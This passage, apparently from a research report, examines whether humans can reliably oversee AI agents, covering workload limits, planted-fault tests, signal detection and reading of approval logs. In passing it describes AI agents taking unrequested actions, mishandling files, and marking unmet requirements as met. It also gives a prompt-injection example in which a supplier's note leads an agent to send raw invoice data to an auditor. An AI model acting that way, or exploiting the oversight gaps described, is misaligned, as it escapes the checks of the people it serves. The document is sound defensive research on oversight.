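A strict rule raised the alarm most of the time, including when people were coping. A lenient rule rarely raised a false alarm but missed more than half of the breakdown time and reacted minutes late. No combination of distance and duration worked well for everyone. The best distance for an individual ranged from 10 to 25 pixels, and the best duration from 5 to 25 seconds. One participant's best rule detected nearly all of the breakdown time with almost no false alarms, while another's detected about 70% and wrongly flagged about 40% of the normal time.

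In *Detection of operator performance breakdown in a multitask environment*, Yoo reports two further experiments with the same people. When they did the three tasks again, the same 12 broke down, but the thresholds from the first experiment did not work reliably in the second. Yoo also found no evidence that pulse rate could detect a breakdown. In the last experiment, participants did only the joystick task, which became harder in much the same way as before, but nobody reported a breakdown. The limit therefore depended on the whole combination of tasks. If the same is true of oversight, testing people on approvals alone will overestimate how many they can handle alongside their other duties.

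Difficulty always increased with time in these experiments, so tiredness may have contributed to the breakdowns, although the last experiment suggests that it was not enough to cause them. Participants also reported their own breakdowns, and the researchers had no independent evidence to confirm these reports. The person with the smallest average tracking error of all 15 reported a breakdown, while one of the three who never did had a larger average error than ten of the twelve who did.

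### Why no single limit fits every job

That mismatch between how people felt and how they performed is common. The psychologists Hancock and Matthews call it an insensitivity when one measure stays flat while another changes, and a dissociation when the two move in opposite directions. A workload rating that stays flat while performance falls is especially dangerous in oversight, because an overseer who doesn't feel overloaded has no reason to ask for help.

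In Schvaneveldt and colleagues' results, workload ratings and task performance sometimes disagreed. People responded more slowly when marks appeared in a random order than when they mostly followed a pattern, but they did not rate the random order as significantly more work. The slowdown was small, so the ratings may have been too coarse to detect it. In the joystick task, a faster target raised the ratings but did not affect how well people counted tones. Someone who measured only tone counting would have concluded that the extra demand was harmless.

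People can maintain their performance as workload rises by changing how they work. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) describes a 1971 study by Sperandio in which air traffic controllers dealt with an unexpected rise in traffic by spending less time on each aircraft. Controllers may also drop minor tasks, hand work to a colleague or keep aircraft out of their sector. An overseer who rushes reviews to keep up with a growing queue will also seem to be coping, unless someone checks the quality of the reviews.

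The National Research Council found little direct evidence that air traffic controllers make more errors when they are overloaded. In Canada, operating errors occurred mostly at low to moderate workload, and a study of US controllers had similar results. This may be partly because controllers spend much of their time in light traffic. If 80% of working hours are quiet and workload has no effect on the error rate, 80% of errors will happen in quiet hours. The council also mentions a 1996 study by Endsley and Rodgers that appeared to show more errors as workload rose, at least at the high end. It concluded that both very high and very low demand can impair performance.

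Any limit also changes with skill. Schvaneveldt and colleagues give the example of student pilots, who find landing an aircraft much less work after practice. Which tasks are combined matters too. A controller can easily talk to a pilot while looking at the radar screen but cannot easily talk while listening to another controller, even though both combinations take the same amount of time. An overseer could probably watch a progress display during a phone call but would struggle to read an agent's explanation.

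NASA-TLX has no agreed cut-off. In experiments by Kuo and colleagues, people who questioned an awkward chatbot to solve a mystery rated the workload at 345 out of 600 on average, higher than the overseer's 330 in the example above. The researchers had excluded anyone who got more than a third of the answers wrong, so these participants could still do the task adequately. With a cut-off of 300, the task would have counted as too much for them. *In search of the redline* (Young, 2021) observes that after decades of work researchers still have no real consensus on what mental workload is, and calls the limits of both overload and underload elusive.

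### Setting a limit for one job and one group

An organisation can still find a limit for its own overseers, because it only needs to know when that team, doing that job with those tools, stops meeting the standard. The same number doesn't have to work for both pilots and programmers.

Suppose a company requires reviewers to stop 90% of the faulty actions that an AI agent proposes. It has them work at four rates, on different days and in a random order so that tiredness doesn't build up along with the load. Since the company has planted the faults, it knows how many there are. The results might look like this:

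| Requests per hour | Faulty actions stopped | Average NASA-TLX rating |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 96% | 44 |
| 20 | 93% | 52 |
| 25 | 84% | 61 |
| 30 | 70% | 66 |

The team's limit lies between 20 and 25 requests an hour, which corresponds to a rating between 52 and 61. If reviewers later give ratings in the high fifties at 20 requests an hour, the requests have probably become harder and the company has reason to test again. The rating is a warning sign only because the company also measured the team's performance, so a rating of 58 at another company would not show that its reviewers were near their limit.

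The team average can also hide differences between reviewers. At 20 requests an hour, one reviewer might stop 99% of the faults and another 80%. An organisation that needs every shift to meet the standard has to set the limit for its slower reviewers or give each person a separate limit. The experiments by Schvaneveldt and colleagues and by Yoo and colleagues support individual limits, because their methods worked better when fitted to one person.

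Yoo's second experiment suggests that even local limits may not stay reliable for long. The thresholds did not carry over, even though the people, tasks and simulator were the same. Those thresholds were for detecting a breakdown as it happened, which is harder than finding a safe workload in advance, and the same 12 people did break down both times. It seems reasonable to measure a local limit again when the agents, the interface or the staff change.

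### When there is too little to do

An overseer with very little to do may also perform badly, because attention drifts. Many researchers describe the relation between workload and performance as an upside-down U, with the best performance at moderate workload. In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) thesis, Hart (2010) tested low workload with long, quiet missions.

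Each participant supervised four simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. Automation planned the routes, and the participant had to approve new plans, identify targets and authorise strikes on hostile ones. One target appeared each hour, and two of the four were hostile. Three participants at a time sat together in a mock control room with internet access, magazines and snacks, while a camera recorded them. Each received $125, and the best performer could win a $250 gift card. Because of software failures, Hart had complete data for only 30 of the 39 participants.

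The mission required people to act for only 1.87% of the time, about four and a half minutes in four hours. They kept themselves busy for 11.4% of the time, mostly by requesting extra plans and searches. Even so, the video showed that they were distracted for 44% of the time on average, reading, checking email, doing homework or talking. They gave the screen their undivided attention for 34% of the time and watched it while doing something else for the remaining 22%. Undivided attention fell over the first three hours and then levelled off.

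More than a third of the participants destroyed both hostile targets, but five destroyed neither. Hart compared them with people in an earlier, busier experiment on a similar simulation. Nobody in that experiment destroyed all five hostile targets, but everyone destroyed at least one. Hart concluded that low workload did not necessarily reduce performance, and the data did not confirm the upside-down U. The comparison is loose, however, because the busier missions lasted ten minutes and had more targets.

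Participants succeeded in different ways. The winner, a 19-year-old student, gave the screen undivided attention 75% of the time. The runner-up spent about two hours in a political argument with another participant but turned back to the mission about 42 times an hour. Attention and performance were only weakly related (a correlation of 0.37, just short of statistical significance), perhaps because frequent glances were enough for targets that stayed available for hours. Frequent glances would be less effective for overseeing an AI agent that can delete a database in ten seconds.

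For oversight, the spread of results matters more than the average. The quiet mission was feasible in the nuclear regulators' sense, because some people did everything it required, but it was not reliable. An analyst working from the 1.87% would have concluded that the overseer had almost unlimited time, and could not have predicted that one person in six would destroy no hostile targets. The experiment doesn't show that a quiet watch must fail, because Hart's control room was full of distractions and the participants were not professionals with a career at stake. But they watched for only one session, while a real overseer may do so for months.

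One explanation for poor performance under a light load, which psychologists call the theory of malleable attentional resources, is that mental capacity shrinks when a job demands little, so the person has less available when a problem arises. Hart thought the results fitted the theory, because people for whom the mission required more work also responded more slowly to messages, even though nobody was close to being overloaded. But Hart counted the time people took over each required task as part of the required work, so someone who was just slow would have had both more required work and slower responses. Young, who helped develop the theory, now suggests that it, and perhaps underload itself, may apply only to automated systems. The theory would still be just as relevant to people who oversee AI.

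A quiet job can also be hard work. The National Research Council cites studies in which people watching for rare signals reported as much mental workload as people solving problems or making decisions. An overseer may therefore have a utilisation of 2% and a high NASA-TLX rating, because utilisation counts only the time spent acting, while the rating includes the effort of staying alert for something that rarely happens.

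### Predicting ratings with language models

People can normally rate a task's workload only after doing it. Kuo and colleagues tested whether a language model could predict these ratings in advance, which would let designers compare versions of an oversight tool before recruiting anyone. They gave 162 people one of three tasks: drafting emails, shopping on a mock website, or solving a mystery by questioning a chatbot. Each person did an ordinary version, a more complex version and a badly presented version, then rated each on NASA-TLX. In the more complex shopping task, for instance, some items were available only in packs. On the badly presented website, product names appeared only when the mouse passed over the pictures.

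The researchers used four kinds of prompt to ask Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate the workload of the same tasks. They told it to answer as an AI or to imagine being a person, and either to read the task materials or to carry out the task first. Its ratings were closest to people's when it was told to imagine being a person and carry out the task. The table compares those ratings with people's, as totals out of 600.

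| Task | Rated by | Ordinary version | More complex version | Badly presented version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | People | 288 | 318 | 308 |
| Emails | Model | 57 | 92 | 112 |
| Website | People | 122 | 158 | 201 |
| Website | Model | 119 | 185 | 150 |
| Chatbot | People | 277 | 345 | 314 |
| Chatbot | Model | 102 | 138 | 133 |

The model always rated the harder versions above the ordinary one, as people did. Its scores for the emails and the chatbot were far too low, and on both the email and website tasks it put the two harder versions in the wrong order. Only the website result is solid evidence of a reversal, because people rated the two harder email versions almost the same. On the website task, the model's explanations did not mention the hidden product names, which may be why it underrated the badly presented version. Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5 also reversed the order of the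 email versions.

Kuo and colleagues report a correlation of up to 0.83 between the model's ratings and people's, but this is less impressive than it sounds because they calculated it across all six scales as well as across the versions of each task. A model that rated typing as low in physical effort would produce part of that correlation even if it gave easy and hard versions the same ratings. They also showed that a simple correction could bring the model's scores much closer to people's, but they fitted and tested the correction on the same ratings, so it would probably do worse on a new task.

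A designer could use such a model to check whether a change to an approval screen is likely to add work. Kuo and colleagues advise caution in using it to choose between two different changes, the kind of comparison it got wrong for the website. The model cannot provide a workload limit, because the experiments compared its predictions only with people's own ratings of their workload. Even a perfect prediction of an overseer's rating would not show whether that overseer would notice a faulty action.

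## Experiments that count the failures people miss

To find out how many faults an overseer lets through, researchers run a planted-fault test, in which they insert known failures into the overseer's work and record which ones the overseer stops. The hit rate is the share of faults the overseer stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound actions the overseer stops by mistake.

### The complacency experiments

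Psychologists were testing people this way long before AI agents existed. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions on a computer flight simulation. Participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The researchers measured how well participants caught the malfunctions that the routine missed.

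They also varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant group were substantially worse at catching the routine's failures than those in the alternating group. They seem to have settled on how much to check and then stopped adjusting it.

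When people only had to monitor the systems, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. The failures were therefore visible enough to catch, and people missed them because they were also doing the tracking and fuel-management tasks. In Yoo's joystick experiments, too, people coped better with one task on its own than alongside others. The sessions in the monitoring experiment were short, however, so it does not show that people who only monitor would keep catching failures as well for a whole shift.

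Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not cure it. If so, replacing an overseer with a more experienced one will often not help.

### Choosing the faults

An experiment's result can depend heavily on which faults it includes. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 34 people without software backgrounds allow or deny each of 18 actions that an AI assistant proposed during a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants blocked 60% of these and allowed 94% of the actions that the task required. But only 12% of them refused an unrequested phone call to the airport, while 79% refused a public post saying that the user was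 travelling. If the test had used only phone calls, the same people would have appeared to miss most overreach.

Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the day's tasks did not call for it, but a participant who approved $12 of travel insurance may have wanted it. A transfer to the wrong bank account is a better fault to plant because nobody would want it.

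Faults also differ in where the evidence lies. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so an overseer who sees only the request can't catch the fault, however carefully they read it. If researchers plant faults of this kind behind an ordinary prompt, they can't use a low hit rate to judge the overseer, because the prompt left out the evidence.

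Researchers must also decide how often faults occur. Frequent faults give more data from each person but also put people on guard. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the study of people overseeing a coding agent, the agent's program visibly failed its checks in some tasks and passed them with a hidden defect in others. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Still, a test in which every third item is faulty may well keep people more alert than a job in which one item in a thousand is.

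Participants who are warned that there are faults to find will look for them, while unwarned participants will behave more as they would on an ordinary day, though some may not realise that catching faults is their job. To find out whether oversight is feasible, researchers should ideally test both groups on the same faults. The warned group stands in for the competent and motivated replacement. If its members catch the faults and the unwarned group does not, the job is possible but people do not do it reliably. If both groups miss them, the overseer probably lacks the information, time or skill.

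Scoring has to cover sound actions as well as faulty ones, because an overseer can catch every faulty action by refusing everything. An overall accuracy score is not enough, because reviewers who make different errors can get the same score. Suppose 10 of 100 requests are faulty. A reviewer who approves all 100 is right 90 times, and so is one who stops 8 of the faulty requests and 8 of the sound ones. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes this point about AI tools for forensic analysts. Two tools may lead to equally accurate decisions even though one makes people demand more evidence and the other less.

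### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a much larger test. In manual mode, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks the user's permission before it runs commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

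Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command, while the company's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The sample is large enough that the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. It is less clear how far the figure applies outside the study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the purpose, so they had no files or customers of their own to lose. Someone whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. The testers also faced only one dangerous command, in work that had probably looked safe until then, though this makes the test more like real use than one with frequent faults would be.

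Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result could mean two very different things. Everyone may catch about one command in seven, in which case a second, independent reviewer would raise the hit rate to about 25% and looking for better reviewers would be pointless. Or one tester in seven may read every prompt while the rest read none, and a company could solve much of the problem by identifying the careful ones. Showing each tester several dangerous commands would have revealed which was true.

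The fall from 17% to 5% may reflect approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not report randomly assigning testers to meet the command early or late. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest, or who had given their agents the kind of work that produces many prompts. They might have blocked few commands even at the start. A cleaner design would randomize the position of the dangerous prompt before the session began and count everyone who was due to see it, including those who stopped early.

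Anthropic sells the product that contains the automated check, and it published these results to explain why it was making that check the default. This commercial interest is a reason to want someone else to repeat the study, particularly as the announcement does not list the commands. But it gives little reason to think that the true hit rate is high, because that rate would have to be six times the reported one for the testers to have stopped even 80% of the commands.

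The study cannot establish that the job was infeasible, because it had no group of testers whom Anthropic had warned to look out for dangerous commands. If a warned group had blocked nearly all the dangerous commands, the failures would be due to the routine of approving prompts. If a warned group had also failed, that would suggest that many testers could not recognise the danger at all.

### Poor detection or reluctance to object

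An overseer may approve a dangerous command because it looks just like a safe one, or because it looks a little suspicious but not enough to stop work. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task, in which the overseer searches for cues that something is wrong.

The theory assumes that every request arouses some amount of suspicion. Faulty requests usually arouse more than sound ones, but not always. If we plot how often each level of suspicion occurs for each kind of request, we get two overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity is the distance between their peaks, measured in standard deviations. When it is zero, the overseer cannot tell sound requests from faulty ones. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the overseer objects, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. A positive criterion means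 the overseer leans towards approval, and a negative one means the overseer leans towards refusal.

We can calculate both from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 16% becomes about −1 and 2.5% becomes about −2.

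Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for its testers, so any calculation has to borrow one. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts in real use. If the testers had wrongly refused 3% of safe commands, then

sensitivity = z(13.6%) − z(3%) = −1.10 − (−1.88) = 0.78

criterion = −½ × (−1.10 − 1.88) = 1.49

This would mean weak sensitivity and a strong bias towards approval. A reviewer with the same sensitivity and no bias would stop 65% of the dangerous commands but also refuse 35% of the safe ones, which is too many for anyone to work that way for long. Such reviewers would therefore need to get better at recognising danger, because telling them to be stricter would not be enough.

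The calculation is only an illustration, because the 3% comes from other people doing other work. It is also not a true false-alarm rate, since some of their rejections were correct. If the testers had wrongly refused only 1% of safe commands, their sensitivity would be much higher, at 1.23.

The same gap makes it impossible to say why testers did worse later in the session. If false alarms stayed at 3% throughout, sensitivity fell from 0.93 to 0.24, and testers had almost stopped distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones. But if false alarms dropped from 3% to about 0.5%, sensitivity did not change and testers had only become more reluctant to object. Researchers disagree in the same way about what causes the vigilance decrement. The cause matters because rest might restore attention, while making refusals quick and free of blame might work better against reluctance.

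*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies these formulas to people who check AI-assisted work, and addresses a problem with tests that have few faults. Someone who catches every fault has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of faults, so a person who catches six out of six scores 6.5 / 7, or 93%. With a single fault, the only possible scores are 25% and 75%, so a test like Anthropic's can estimate sensitivity for the group but not for any one tester.

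### Better prompts

Hossain and colleagues recorded hits and false alarms from the same people. Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each judged 12 requests from an agent, six of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens, with 20 people per screen. The first gave a short description of the action. The second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant events and put their combined effect in one statement, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor. Volunteers still had to judge for themselves whether this broke the user's rule.

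The table gives their results, with sensitivity and criterion calculated from the pooled decisions on each screen.

| Approval screen | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Criterion | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 57% | 10% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23 seconds |
| Full log | 68% | 13% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 39 seconds |
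| Linked events and combined effect | 76% | 14% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33 seconds |

People stopped more unsafe requests with the fuller screens partly because they were better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones and partly because they objected more readily. If they had only become more willing to object, the hit rate with the fourth screen would have been about 67% and the false-alarm rate about 21%. The actual hit rate was higher and the false-alarm rate was lower.

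Most of the improvement came from adding information. The fourth screen's advantage over the full log is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate 8 fewer unsafe approvals per 100 with the fourth screen, with a plausible range from 20 fewer to 4 more. With each of these two screens, people approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of steps.

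Good decisions also took longer. The fourth screen doubled the time per request compared with the short description, and average NASA-TLX workload rose from 27 to 43. An overseer who could just keep up with the short descriptions would fall behind with the fourth screen. An organisation therefore needs to use the hit rate and review time from the same screen when it calculates whether oversight is feasible.

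### Why frequent faults flatter the overseer

Half of the requests in that experiment were unsafe, which would be extraordinary in real work. The best criterion depends on how common faults are. In the theory, an overseer who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes low should object when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty request as from a sound one, where

β = (sound requests / faulty requests) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

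This formula simplifies the one in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, which also counts the value of correct decisions.

Suppose that missing a fault is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and that the overseer has a sensitivity of 1.26, as people had with the short description. If half of the requests are faulty, β is 0.05 and the overseer should refuse almost everything. If one request in 100 is faulty, β is about 5, and the overseer does best by stopping only 26% of the faulty requests, with false alarms on about 3% of the sound ones. Stopping more faults would cause more harm through extra false alarms than it prevented.

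A low hit rate does not prove that an overseer is careless. When faults are rare and the evidence is weak, a sensible person may settle on the same rate. If the organisation needs 90% of faults stopped, and an overseer with a sensitivity of 1.26 tries to reach that target by objecting more readily, they will also object to about 51% of sound requests. Oversight to that standard is infeasible unless overseers get better evidence or someone can first filter out most of the sound requests.

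A high hit rate from a test full of faults has the opposite weakness. The participants expect trouble and object readily, and the same people may approve far more back at work, where trouble is rare. Researchers can reduce this problem by planting faults at a realistic rate over a long period, which is slow, or by reporting sensitivity, which is supposed to depend less on how readily people object.

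### Checking an agent's finished work

Many overseers look at an agent's work only when it is done. In *Looks Fine to Me*, each participant had the agent write six short programs. Two of them had a silent defect, meaning that the program passed the automatic checks but broke one of the requirements. In one task, the program was supposed to subtract refunds when totaling a customer's charges, but it ignored them. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that every requirement was met.

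Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. The researchers followed what people did in each case, so they could see where people went wrong on the rest.

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory check | 65 |
| Checked something related to the risks of the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
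| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed a defect another way. The largest loss came at the second stage, where in 23 cases people reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work. Neither was likely to expose the defect. In the refund task, a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it immediately, because the balance should have been zero. Someone who measured only whether people checked would have passed 92% of these cases.

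Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three programs had done. Success with silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants did not check more often, but more of their checks were relevant. One participant said that failing a task made them suspect a trap in the questions. The rise suggests that many of the earlier misses were avoidable, though practice may explain part of it. But success varied a lot by task, with participants fixing 75% of the refund defects and only 8% of those in another task.

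*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people check the work records of an agent that browses the web. The record lists the agent's plan and actions, with screenshots. The agent made enough mistakes that the researchers did not need to plant any. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

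In the first study, participants gave the agent several jobs at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. The final answer was wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. The most common error, which happened six times, was that the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

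In the second study, people judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when it was a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so easier questions may explain some of the gap. People's written explanations are more informative than the gap, because those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows mostly the agent's plan, and a sensible plan is poor evidence that the agent carried it out properly.

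For the third study, the researchers built a new screen organized around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant parts of the record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary record and four with the new screen. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web, including to redo the task themselves.

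Accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary record and 77.1% with the new screen, or 35 and 37 correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each screen. The whole gain came from the right answers, of which participants rejected two with the ordinary record and none with the new screen. With the new screen they spent less time on the errors they found (230 seconds instead of 271), but they were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer (an average of 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale).

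The researchers suspect that green check marks contributed to the missed failures. The screen marked a requirement as met whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if the agent was wrong. The researchers prepared these marks by hand and deliberately copied the agent's mistakes. This made the test much more useful than one with a perfect summary, because a real summary would repeat many of the agent's errors and might add its own.

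The third study had so few participants that its averages could easily shift in a larger study, and the effect on people's confidence when they were wrong could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. Even so, it comes closer to testing feasibility than Anthropic's study does. The participants knew that their only job was to decide whether each answer was right. They had experience with agents, could consult the full record and the web, and spent an average of nearly four minutes on each answer. They still accepted 46% of the wrong answers. An overseer with other answers waiting would probably not do better.

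### Testing people with an AI that is wrong

So far the overseer has had to judge what an AI did. In many jobs the AI instead gives advice about something the person can also see, such as a patient or a scan. Even a skilled person who could have done the job alone may not notice when the advice is bad.

Morey, Rayo and Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, tested this with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes the experiment. Each participant reviewed ten real intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient. Good performance meant high concern for patients who went on to have an emergency and low concern for the others. Participants worked without AI, with an AI prediction of how likely an emergency was, with AI notes that highlighted relevant data, or with both. They saw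 the patient's vital signs and laboratory results in every condition.

Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Performance could fall by more than 100% because the researchers measured how well people separated emergencies from other cases. Suppose that participants without AI rated emergencies 4 points higher than other cases on average. A fall of 100% would remove that gap, and a fall of 120% would leave them slightly more worried about the patients who were fine.

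The misleading predictions did the most harm in cases that participants handled easily on their own. Participants had the skill and information they needed but followed the prediction instead. The notes barely helped, even when the data they highlighted did not support the prediction. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo thought it outweighed everything else. A less prominent display might have had a smaller effect.

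Most participants were undergraduates, and they rated past cases on a screen instead of caring for patients. A nurse on a ward could look at the patient or ask a colleague. Experience may not help much, though. In AI Frontiers, the three researchers write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. They are also promoting their own testing method, which compares people's performance when the AI does well, moderately and badly.

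The case for testing with bad advice does not depend on their method. Suppose that a tool is right in 95% of cases, and that nurses do 60% better with it when it is right and 110% worse when it is wrong. On average they do about 50% better. A hospital that looked only at this average would see a large benefit and miss that its nurses were no longer a check on the tool in the one case out of 20 when it was wrong. If the hospital tested ten typical cases, there would be a 60% chance that the tool was right in all of them, leaving no errors for the nurses to catch.

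## Surveys and usage records of people overseeing AI

A planted-fault test takes effort to set up and covers only a few hours of someone's work. Ordinary operation produces daily records of what overseers approved and refused, how long they took, how often they interrupted the system, how many requests were waiting, and which settings they changed. Researchers can also survey overseers about their habits. Records and surveys cover far more people than most experiments, but neither shows which faults people missed, and every worrying pattern in the records could also have an innocent explanation.

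| Record | Possible sign of trouble | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | The overseer approves nearly everything | Nearly everything was sound |
| Review time | Decisions take less time than reading the request | The overseer has seen the same request before |
| Interruptions | The overseer hardly ever steps in | The system made few mistakes |
| Queue length | Requests pile up during a shift | The system waits safely until someone answers |
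| Settings | The overseer turns approval prompts off | The system runs in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do little damage |

### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to figures that Anthropic published in August 2026. The company thinks many of them click through by reflex. That may well be true, but we can't tell from the approval rate alone. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are faulty. A reviewer who rejected exactly those 30, one who rejected 30 at random, and one who rejected 30 sound requests would all have approved 97%.

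| Reviewer | Faulty requests stopped (of 30) | Sound requests refused (of 970) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 30 | 0 | 97% |
| Catches half the faults | 15 | 15 | 97% |
| Refuses 30 requests at random | about 1 | about 29 | 97% |

An approval rate becomes informative once someone has estimated separately how many requests are faulty. An overseer who refuses 3% of requests cannot have stopped more faults than that, so

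highest possible hit rate = share of requests refused / share of requests that are faulty

If 10% of the requests were faulty, the overseer stopped at most 30% of them. If 5% were faulty, the overseer stopped at most 60% of them, and if 3% or fewer were faulty, the overseer could have stopped all of them. Anthropic says only that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, which Anthropic takes as a sign that people examine plans more closely than single requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that a raw command on a single line gives reviewers the least information and that plans and previews of file changes give the most. But people also reject plans because they prefer another approach or forgot to mention something. Once they have corrected the plan, most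 of the commands that carry it out should be acceptable, so even a perfectly attentive user would reject plans more often than commands. The 39% does show that users don't approve everything the agent proposes.

The 97% also excludes every action the agent no longer has to ask about. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain commands without a prompt, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. About 62% of users had at some point switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

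Changes in settings can move the approval rate even if users read prompts as carefully as before. When a user exempts routine file searches, the remaining prompts are riskier on average, and an attentive user will refuse more of them. When the least patient users switch prompts off, the people still answering them are more careful on average. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier approval rate of 93% for Claude Code as evidence of approval fatigue. The refusal rate has since fallen from 7% to 3%, and the cause could be fatigue, a better agent or new settings.

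Reports of damage suggest that an approval rate can miss a lot about how well users oversee agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative; for example, it showed a routine-looking command that runs a script but not what the script would do. A few reports had both problems. People mostly write such reports after something has gone wrong, so the counts cannot show how often either problem leads to harm.

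Designers can build a misreading of approval rates into their tools. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns how often to check in with its user. It learns from refusals and corrections as well as approvals, but when the researchers set it up with the histories of simulated developers, it treated an approval rate of 90% or more as a preference for fewer check-ins. By that rule, the average Claude Code user would get fewer check-ins, whether satisfied or just tired. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue.

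### Finding out whether anyone read the request

Review times can reveal approvals made too quickly for the user to have considered them. An adult who reads 240 words a minute needs 30 seconds to read a 120-word explanation, so a user who approves the command after four seconds has not read it. A long review time is much weaker evidence that the user considered the command, because the user may have left the prompt open while doing something else, or may have read every word without understanding what the command would do.

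Comparing individual review times is more useful than averaging them. An overseer who takes three seconds whether the agent wants to list files or delete a database is not adjusting to the risk. If reviews get shorter as the queue gets longer, the overseer is probably rushing, as Sperandio's air traffic controllers did when traffic rose.

An independent audit of approved cases comes closer to measuring the hit rate. Suppose an overseer approved 970 requests and refused 30. An auditor re-examines the 30 refused requests and finds that 20 of them were faulty. The auditor then checks a random 300 of the approved requests, spending as long as necessary on each, and finds 3 faulty ones. That suggests about 10 faulty requests among the 970 approved, so the overseer stopped roughly 20 of 30 faulty requests, a hit rate of 67%.

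This estimate rests on three discovered faults, so the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. Planting faults gives a more precise answer for less work. An audit has the advantage of using real faults at their real frequency, but the auditor needs better evidence than the overseer had, because an auditor who sees only the same prompts will miss many of the same faults.

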